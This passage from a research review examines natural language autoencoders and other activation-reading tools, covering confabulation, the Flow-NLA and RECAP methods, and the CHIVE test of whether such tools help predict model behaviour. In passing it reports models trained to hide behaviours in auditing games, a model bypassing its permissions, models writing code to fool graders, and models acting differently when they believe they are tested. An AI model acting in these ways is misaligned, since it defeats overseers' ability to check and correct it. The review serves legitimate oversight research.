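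The researchers also tested whether explanations distinguish between similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They compared the probability that the judge assigned to the right answer when given the text's own explanation and when given the similar text's explanation. The gap widened during training, mostly because the similar text's explanation became more misleading and less because the text's own explanation became more helpful. Without any explanation, the judge assigned the right answer a probability of 50%. Late in training, the text's own explanation raised this to a typical value of between 68% and 82%, depending on the model.

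### Does training increase confabulation?

The rate of false claims stayed flat during Anthropic's training, but confabulation rose in the three-judge study, which reran the training on open models. Confabulation's correlation with the FVE was 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.96 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.90 for Apertus-v1.5-8B.

These correlations overstate the disagreement, because their index averages the rate of unsupported claims with the number of writing defects, and Anthropic also saw writing quality decline. But the separate measures of unsupported content also rose, by up to 11 percentage points, and Zhang and Turner's normal NLA became less truthful.

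The remaining difference has several possible causes. The open models are probably much smaller than Opus 4.6, and their NLAs write at most 150 tokens, compared with about 500 for Anthropic's. Anthropic's grader assessed only claims that the text could confirm or refute, while the newer judge also counts claims that the text neither supports nor contradicts. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time.

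A claim without support in the text may still be true of the activation. A source-support judge would mark "a poem about a rabbit" as unsupported at the line break in the carrot rhyme, although steering gave that claim some support. A claim can also be true of the text but false of the activation, as in the ferry example.

The judge skips predictions about later text and claims about hidden computation, so its error rates don't cover the claims people most want NLAs for. Among the claims it assesses, cases like the rabbit are probably a minority. For example, Qwen is unlikely to have represented all three names given for Jonn Hart as his real name.

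### Four directions and a reward for ruling things out

The same paper identifies a kind of information that the usual reward cannot credit. Imagine activations with only two numbers and four equally likely values: right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) and down (0, −1). The reconstructor must give a single estimate u of length 1. If μ is the average of the activations that fit the explanation, the smallest expected squared error is

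2 − 2‖μ‖

With no explanation, the four values average to zero, so the error is 2. If the explanation says "horizontal", it rules out half the possibilities, but right and left also average to zero, so the error is still 2. For example, if the reconstructor guesses "right", its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, which averages to 2. The verbalizer's reward therefore doesn't increase, even though its statement is true and informative.

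*Flow-NLA*, the paper's alternative, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation.

1. The verbalizer writes an explanation z of the activation h.
2. The software mixes the activation, after a fixed rescaling, with random noise ε to get x = a·h + b·ε, where a² + b² = 1.
3. The reconstructor uses x and z to estimate the noise.
4. The verbalizer's reward is higher when this estimate is closer to the real noise, over a range of noise levels.

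As a formula, the reward is

R(h, z) = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂(x, λ, z)‖² dλ

Here ε̂ is the estimated noise, E is the average over random draws of noise, and λ = log(a²/b²) runs from −8, where x is almost all noise, to 8, where it is almost all signal.

In the paper's illustration, the true activation is "right", b is 0.6 times a, and the noisy copy, divided by a, is (0.55, 0.5). This point is about as close to "up" as to "right". Without an explanation, the probabilities are 51% for right, 44% for up, and 2% to 3% each for left and down. The best estimate of the activation is the average of the four directions weighted by these probabilities, (0.48, 0.41), which has a squared error of 0.44. The explanation "horizontal" eliminates up and down. The probability of right rises to 95%, the best estimate becomes (0.91, 0), and the error falls to 0.008. Over the whole range of noise, "horizontal" earns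 more reward than an uninformative explanation by about log 2, the information gained by halving the number of possibilities.

The next table compares Flow-NLA with NLAs that the researchers trained in the usual way.

| Subject model and reward | Properties of the text | Next passage | Model's response | Claims without support | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, usual | 79.7% | 97.6% | 74.9% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
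| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 96.6% | 72.9% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B, usual | 84.2% | 96.2% | 82.4% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 96.2% | 84.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, usual | 77.5% | 96.0% | 73.6% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 95.4% | 69.6% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Unsupported claims became 9 to 17 percentage points less common, with little change in usefulness. Flow-NLA mostly prevented the usual deterioration during training. Its rates of unsupported claims late in training were near or below those after the warm start, but six to seven claims in ten were still unsupported. The researchers also warn that differences in how they ran the models make it hard to attribute the whole improvement to the reward.

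The theory doesn't predict this improvement. A verbalizer that wrote "vertical" for every horizontal activation could earn the same Flow-NLA reward once the reconstructor had learned the swap. The researchers acknowledge that the reward may still favour unsupported wording. The results may be better because the new reward approximates a likelihood, so it heavily penalises an explanation that makes the real activation look nearly impossible, which may discourage confident wrong guesses.

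### Rewarding facts, or changing the subject model

A more direct approach is to reward true statements. The researcher who swapped names and numbers tried this on Qwen3.6-27B, adding a reward term for the share of names and numbers in the explanation that also occur word for word in the text. If an explanation mentions "Jake" and "17" and the text contains only "Jake", the share is 0.5. Over 800 further training steps, the share rose from 0.12 to 0.42 on passages outside the training data, and the FVE hardly changed (0.413 to 0.419). This suggests that true details can convey the information as well as the false ones that had been conveying much of it.

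This is a preliminary result from one model, and a verbalizer could raise its share by leaving out doubtful names. The larger risk is that the reward trains the verbalizer to restate the text. "Rabbit" would count against an explanation of the carrot rhyme at the line break, because the word has not yet appeared in the text. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* mentions supervision from the source text as an option but argues that it would bias explanations away from what can be learned only from activations.

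NLAs already tend to restate the text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites work by Audrey Anurin, who found that the released NLAs act largely as summarisers. One model's reconstructor could even use explanations written by another model's verbalizer, though the swap undid 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Explanations specific to one model's internals should not transfer so well.

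Dingeto tried a reward that did not refer to the text. It rewarded the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depended on. The reward rose, but a separate check of individual claims found no improvement. The verbalizer had learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, which changed what the reward counted.

A reconstructor can also depend on a claim that is false. In a small artificial setting where every fact was known, Dingeto trained five NLAs in the standard way, and all five developed private codes, meaning false words that the reconstructor relied on. One code used a blank for information that the subject model had not yet read. When a separately trained reconstructor replaced the original, its dependence on the coded words was only 0.08 to 0.23, compared with 0.53 to 0.89 for the original, but it still depended on the true claims.

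These codes are small-scale versions of the cat and dog swap. Full-size NLAs show much less sign of them. In tests on the Qwen NLA, a typical paraphrase by an outside model moved the rebuilt activation only 2% of the way towards that of a different text. But one paraphrase in 20 moved it by more than 25%, and nothing in the wording showed which ones would.

Dingeto concludes that it is better to train the subject model. The method, called RECAP, adds simple linear predictors to the model during its own training:

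total loss = language-modelling loss + w × predictor loss

The predictors must read chosen facts from the activations, such as whether certain words occurred recently, and w sets how much this matters. The subject model therefore learns to keep these facts in an easy-to-read form. On Pythia-160M, with 64 chosen words, any decline in language modelling performance was too small to distinguish from zero. About 44% of the words named by an NLA trained on the resulting model were correct, compared with 6% for an NLA trained on an ordinary version.

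The larger benefit was in checking the NLA's claims. A new probe ranked its true claims above its false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 for the ordinary version. In a harder test, an adversary replaced a true word in an explanation with the false one that best preserved the reconstruction score. The probe still reached 0.95, while the probe for the ordinary version fell to chance.

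RECAP works only for facts that somebody has chosen in advance, whereas much of the appeal of NLAs is that they don't require this choice. The effect also faded within a few hundred steps of further training without the predictors. The probe shows what an activation stores, which may differ from what the model uses. Replacing the activations in Dingeto's model hardly changed its behaviour.

### Identifying an activation and explaining it

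Šekrst and Geld argue that these problems follow from the test itself. To be useful for rebuilding an activation, a description has to distinguish it from other activations, but doesn't have to explain what it does. In their example, an NLA might write that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and marks the model's decision to soften bad news. The part about apologetic words *identifies* the state, while the part about softening bad news *characterises* it by explaining what it is for.

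If the first part is enough to locate the activation, deleting the second doesn't lower the score. Replacing the second part with a false purpose, such as estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only to the extent that the new words change the rebuilt activation. Changing the state and observing the output could distinguish the three versions, because only the original correctly predicts the result.

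The perfect record against explanations of other texts and the 60% record against falsified ones together fit this argument. But the falsified claims were about the text, as were the claims that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted when they found that true claims help reconstruction more than false ones. Nobody has run either test on claims about purpose, so the central part of the argument rests on reasoning about the reward.

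Šekrst and Geld go too far when they conclude that the score is completely insensitive to the characterising part. The steering experiment with odd and even numbers worked by changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation. If the reconstructor had ignored the word, the two rebuilt activations would have been identical, leaving nothing to steer with. Šekrst and Geld accept elsewhere that such words can affect the reconstruction. They seem right to reply that the score rewards only that effect, and that the steering, rather than the score, tested the claim.

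The steering showed that the reconstructor turns "penalized" into a direction with roughly the effect that a penalty should have, but this might have happened even if "rewarded" had been a false description of the original activation. A useful control would be to edit a claim already known to be false. For example, the explanation of the carrot rhyme included a made-up white jacket, so a researcher could change "white jacket" to "black coat" and steer with the difference. If coats then appeared in the poem, successful steering would be only weak evidence that an unedited claim was true. The comparison with a random direction rules out only the possibility that any disturbance of the model would have had the same effect.

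Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can still hold that an explanation's ordinary meaning is connected to the model's behaviour, at least in the cases they tested, and that explanations therefore suggest experiments worth running. Šekrst and Geld can also keep their view that a high FVE is no reason to believe a claim about purpose until someone tests it.

The dispute matters most for evaluation awareness, where Šekrst and Geld doubt that the NLA detects a belief about being tested. The steering results give some evidence against their objection. The two prompts used to derive the steering direction differed in whether they mentioned a test, so the direction is unlikely to represent benchmark formatting alone. Subtracting it lowered the reported awareness, as expected if the unsteered activations already contained something similar. But subtraction might also make the verbalizer mention tests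 less, regardless of what the activations contained. A model can also represent the idea of a test without believing that it is taking one, just as a person can when helping a student revise.

Rewriting prompts to be more realistic, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did, changes both the format and the model's belief. An experiment could vary them independently, for instance with a prompt that presents a question in exact benchmark format but makes clear that a real student needs the answer for homework. If the NLA still reported a test, it would probably be responding to the format.

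Šekrst and Geld also propose a routine check for claims about purpose. They would edit the claim, run both versions through the reconstructor, and see whether the result changes. If it doesn't, they would mark the claim as unverified. If it does, they would steer the model with the difference and see whether it behaves as the claim predicts. They would also print identifying and characterising statements in separate fields, so that readers can see which ones the reconstruction score supports.

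Until a claim about purpose passes such a test, they suggest assuming it is at least as likely to be false as a checkable claim. For the four released NLAs, that minimum would be 76% to 93%. This minimum is a cautious convention, since nobody knows whether verbalizers are more or less accurate about a model's purposes than about its input.

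## Whether explanations help predict what a model will do

Someone who knows why a model did something should be able to predict what it would do if the prompt were slightly different. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) used this idea to test the explanations models give for their own answers. A reader uses the explanation to predict the model's answer to a *counterfactual*, an altered version of the original input. The share of correct predictions measures what they call the explanation's *counterfactual simulatability*.

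In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find there, so its explanation was misleading about its own behavior even though it was true of Morocco. In tests with two possible answers, about 80% of readers' predictions from explanations were right, and plausible explanations did not lead to more accurate predictions than implausible ones.

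However, the predictor might have predicted well without the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has the predictor answer once without the explanation and once with it, and credits the explanation only for any improvement.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, made a similar comparison for three tools that read activations: activation oracles, NLAs and sparse autoencoders with labelled features. None helped a language model predict how editing the prompt would change a subject model's behaviour. All four researchers had worked on activation oracles and three had worked on NLAs, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

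### From an odd behaviour to its cause

The test requires many behaviours whose causes have been checked by experiment. Karvonen and colleagues collected them with a four-stage automated pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits).

1. Sample. The subject model writes 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Screen. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour in a single response.
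3. Investigate. An agent built on Opus 4.6 runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses, and another model uses the yes-or-no question to count how many show the behaviour.
4. Verify. An independent judge rates how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, on a scale from 1 to 10. Only investigations that average at least 8 over five ratings go into the test.

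The judge took no part in the investigation, but it is also Opus 4.6. This is less of a problem because the test relies on the experiments' measured outcomes, not the agent's written explanation.

One investigation began when a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script. The script's function `randomNum(max, min)` returns `Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min`. Calling `randomNum(10, 2)` therefore gives a whole number from 2 to 11, because the function adds 2 to a random whole number from 0 to 9. Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of 30 responses contained this kind of mistake. The agent suspected that the names "max" and "min" caused it, because they suggest upper and lower limits although the function doesn't use them that way.

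| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename max and min to "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename them to "multiplier" and "offset" | 10% |
| Rename them to "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Rename them to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment that explains what the two numbers do | 73% |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% |

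The renaming experiments are good evidence that the names cause most of the errors, and the rest of the script clearly doesn't matter. The agent's report lists as "refuted" the idea that Gemma was avoiding any mention of a bug in order to be helpful. That goes too far, because asking for bugs halved the error rate. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, so they don't treat them as the truth.

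### The prediction test

Each investigation supplies up to two true and two false claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". To avoid borderline cases, the researchers counted a claim as true only if the measured change was at least 50 points, and as false only if it was at most 15. With 30 responses with the edit and 30 without, the standard error of the difference is at most 13 points, so a change of 50 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The false claims come from edits that the agent had thought worth trying, so a predictor can't dismiss them as implausible.

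The researchers also removed claims if the cause was vague, the edit changed several things at once, or the result did not recur when they repeated the experiment. For Gemma, this left 1,294 of 4,433 claims.

The main predictor was Claude Opus 4.8. It read the transcript and the claim, then gave a probability that the claim was true. In three other conditions, it could also call one of the tools up to five times before answering.

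- Activation oracle: in each call, the predictor chose a part of the transcript and asked a question about its activations.
- NLA: each call returned explanations of the activations at up to 32 tokens.
- Sparse autoencoder: each call returned the labels of the 15 most active features at each of up to 32 tokens.

The predictor could not edit the prompt or the activations, because that would have amounted to running the experiment whose result it had to predict.

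The table gives each predictor's AUROC for the Gemma claims, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool did better than the transcript alone for any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions significantly worse. For Opus, Karvonen and colleagues also varied the number of calls and the number of tokens per call. The differences from the transcript-only score ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. A different comparison in the paper, on 1,497 claims, had an interval of about ±0.02, so a benefit of several hundredths would probably have shown up.

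The result was the same with Qwen3-8B as the subject model, with and without written reasoning, and with all 4,433 Gemma claims. It also didn't change when the predictor received the NLA's explanation of every token in short transcripts, or after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the instructions and settings for each tool. The scores of about 0.81 seem to leave plenty of room for improvement, but nobody knows how much improvement is possible without running the experiments.

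### The missing link between cause and behaviour

The tools' outputs nearly always mentioned both the edited feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but the predictor could already see both in the transcript. The prediction depended on whether one caused the other, which the outputs hardly ever addressed. In 479 cases where the edit did change the behaviour, a judge model looked for an explicit statement of this link in the NLA explanations that the predictor had requested. It found such a statement in 3 cases (0.6%). Searching the explanations of every token in the transcript raised the figure only to 1.2%.

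Weaker hints were common, but they appeared for both 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. Adding them to the transcript-only predictions raised the AUROC by 0.001.

Some of the NLA's explanations pointed to the wrong cause. In one case, a user asked Gemma, which could look up information on the streaming site Twitch, what kinds of goals streamers set. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and when the researchers changed that setting, the behaviour disappeared. The NLA's explanations described Gemma as coming up with examples of famous streamers. This was plausible, since xQc is one, but the explanations lowered the predictor's probability for the true claim from 0.56 to 0.32. They may have been right that Gemma represented the name as a famous streamer's, but they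 did not identify where Gemma got it.

The predictor also drew conclusions from what the explanations left out. When a user wanted a small model for a chatbot, Gemma recommended MiniLM, which can't generate text. The proposed edit added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. No NLA explanation mentioned whether a model can generate text, so the predictor reasoned that the edit would have no effect. It lowered its probability of an effect from 0.50 to 0.25, and its prediction was right.

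The same reasoning failed for a tabloid headline about a television star who "gave the crew more than expected". Gemma wrote a story about secret charity, and changing "crew" to "fans" stopped this. The explanation at "crew" mentioned only a 1960s television show. The predictor treated this as evidence that the word didn't matter and lowered its probability from 0.34 to 0.20.

Overall, when the NLA changed the predictor's verdict, the change was usually towards "no effect". Accuracy on false claims rose from 74% to 81%, but accuracy on true claims fell from 73% to 63%.

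The test can't show how many of the outputs were false. A tool that produced only true statements would also score no better than the transcript if those statements repeated what the predictor could already read.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether NLAs suggest causes that nobody would otherwise think of, using four cases from the original NLA paper, including the carrot rhyme, the rigged calculator and the answers in Russian. They described each behaviour without its cause and asked two older Claude models, whose training data predated the paper, to guess the cause. In every case, the cause that the NLA had suggested was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. They accept that NLAs can generate hypotheses in other settings, for example by flagging unusual transcripts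 in a large collection.

### Why the tools did better in auditing games

Karvonen and colleagues chose these tools because they had worked in *auditing games*, where an auditor has to discover something that researchers trained a model to hide. In the secret-word test from their earlier paper on activation oracles, a good strategy is to look for concepts that are active as the model starts its reply but absent from the conversation. This strategy doesn't work for the CHIVE behaviours, because their causes are ordinary features of the prompt.

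The earlier success was also not uniform. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to hide one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. An auditing agent could chat with each model and, in some conditions, use a tool that reads or changes its internals. When the models had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had milder training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. When the models had learned from example conversations instead, the rate stayed at about 34%. With stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. The agent did best with tools that used another language model to write many varied prompts and did not use the audited models' internals.

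Whether a tool finds a planted behaviour can depend on how researchers planted it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models in seven ways to have the same quirk, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. They adjusted the training so that each version showed the quirk about equally often, but the success of activation oracles varied widely. The oracles often did worse when the researchers had mixed the quirk into the model's normal training, which is closer to how unplanned behaviours arise. They usually did much worse on models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model's responses.

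Activations may also contain little information about what a model would do in other circumstances. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B a series of 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the right option in the first 30 and a wrong one in the last. If Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether its answer changed. A judge then tried to tell from the NLA's explanation whether the mark had influenced Qwen. Scores on this test didn't improve after the first 100 of 500 training steps, or with design changes that raised most of the NLA's other scores. Karvonen and colleagues also raise the possibility that the causal link is visible only in a model's weights or circuits, or that it is in the activations but current tools don't reveal it.

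A tool's benefit also depends on which model reads the transcript. In another test by Bazzani and Mossing, Qwen3-8B had to identify things like a writer's native language. It usually did better with NLA explanations of its own activations than with the text. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, which left less for an NLA to add. The predictors in the CHIVE test were all strong models, so the results don't rule out a benefit for weaker ones.

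### Cases where nobody can run the experiment

Anyone who can run the subject model can check a CHIVE claim by editing the prompt, without an activation tool. Karvonen and colleagues offer CHIVE as a proxy for cases that can't be checked this way, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested made a model behave well. They point out that most CHIVE behaviours are simple, like a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. A model that writes code to fool a grader may have clearer internal representations of what it is doing, which would suit the tools better. But the tools' failure on simple, checkable behaviours gives little reason to expect success on harder ones.

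In a comment on Karvonen and colleagues' forum post, one of the researchers, apparently Samuel Marks, calls the test fair but not the best case for such tools. He expects more from them where behavioural experiments are impractical. For example, it is hard to build a realistic test in which a model has the opportunity to kill somebody. A model might also give answers that it represents as flawed but whose flaws are too subtle for people to notice.

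Anthropic uses these tools in the safety reports it publishes with new models, often to draw conclusions about what a model believed. In one case, it concluded that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". Karvonen and colleagues point out in their summary of the work that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions had it thought the strategy illegitimate, which is a causal claim. They advise treating causal claims from activation tools as suggestive evidence only, and testing them by changing the prompt or the activations where possible. They also recommend that reports separate what the transcript already shows from what only the tool revealed. Most of Anthropic's published cases don't do this, so readers can't tell how much the tool contributed.

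### Training models to predict themselves

CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to answer yes or no to whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. On new investigations, both models improved substantially and came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts.

The skill carried over to a task outside the training data, in which a user gives an opinion on a moral dispute and the model agrees. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered that it would have judged differently without the user's opinion. After training, it gave that answer in 82% of cases where the answer was true and 9% where it was false. The larger model still hardly ever gave that answer.

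The trained models were probably not introspecting, because Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. Qwen also predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did when the experiment was reversed. Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak readers predict the effects of edits but misled strong readers, because the explanations named specific edits with confidence and were often wrong.

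*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports evidence that a model has an advantage in describing itself. Qwen3.6-27B was trained, partly on CHIVE-style data, to answer questions about its own conduct, such as whether it had lied or cheated on a coding task. Its mean AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.796 for an activation oracle and 0.684 and 0.647 for two larger models trained on the same data about Qwen. But both larger models scored below an external model that read the transcripts without this training (0.828), so they may just have been poor at reading transcripts. When the models could reason before answering, a strong model that read only the transcript did about as well as the trained Qwen.
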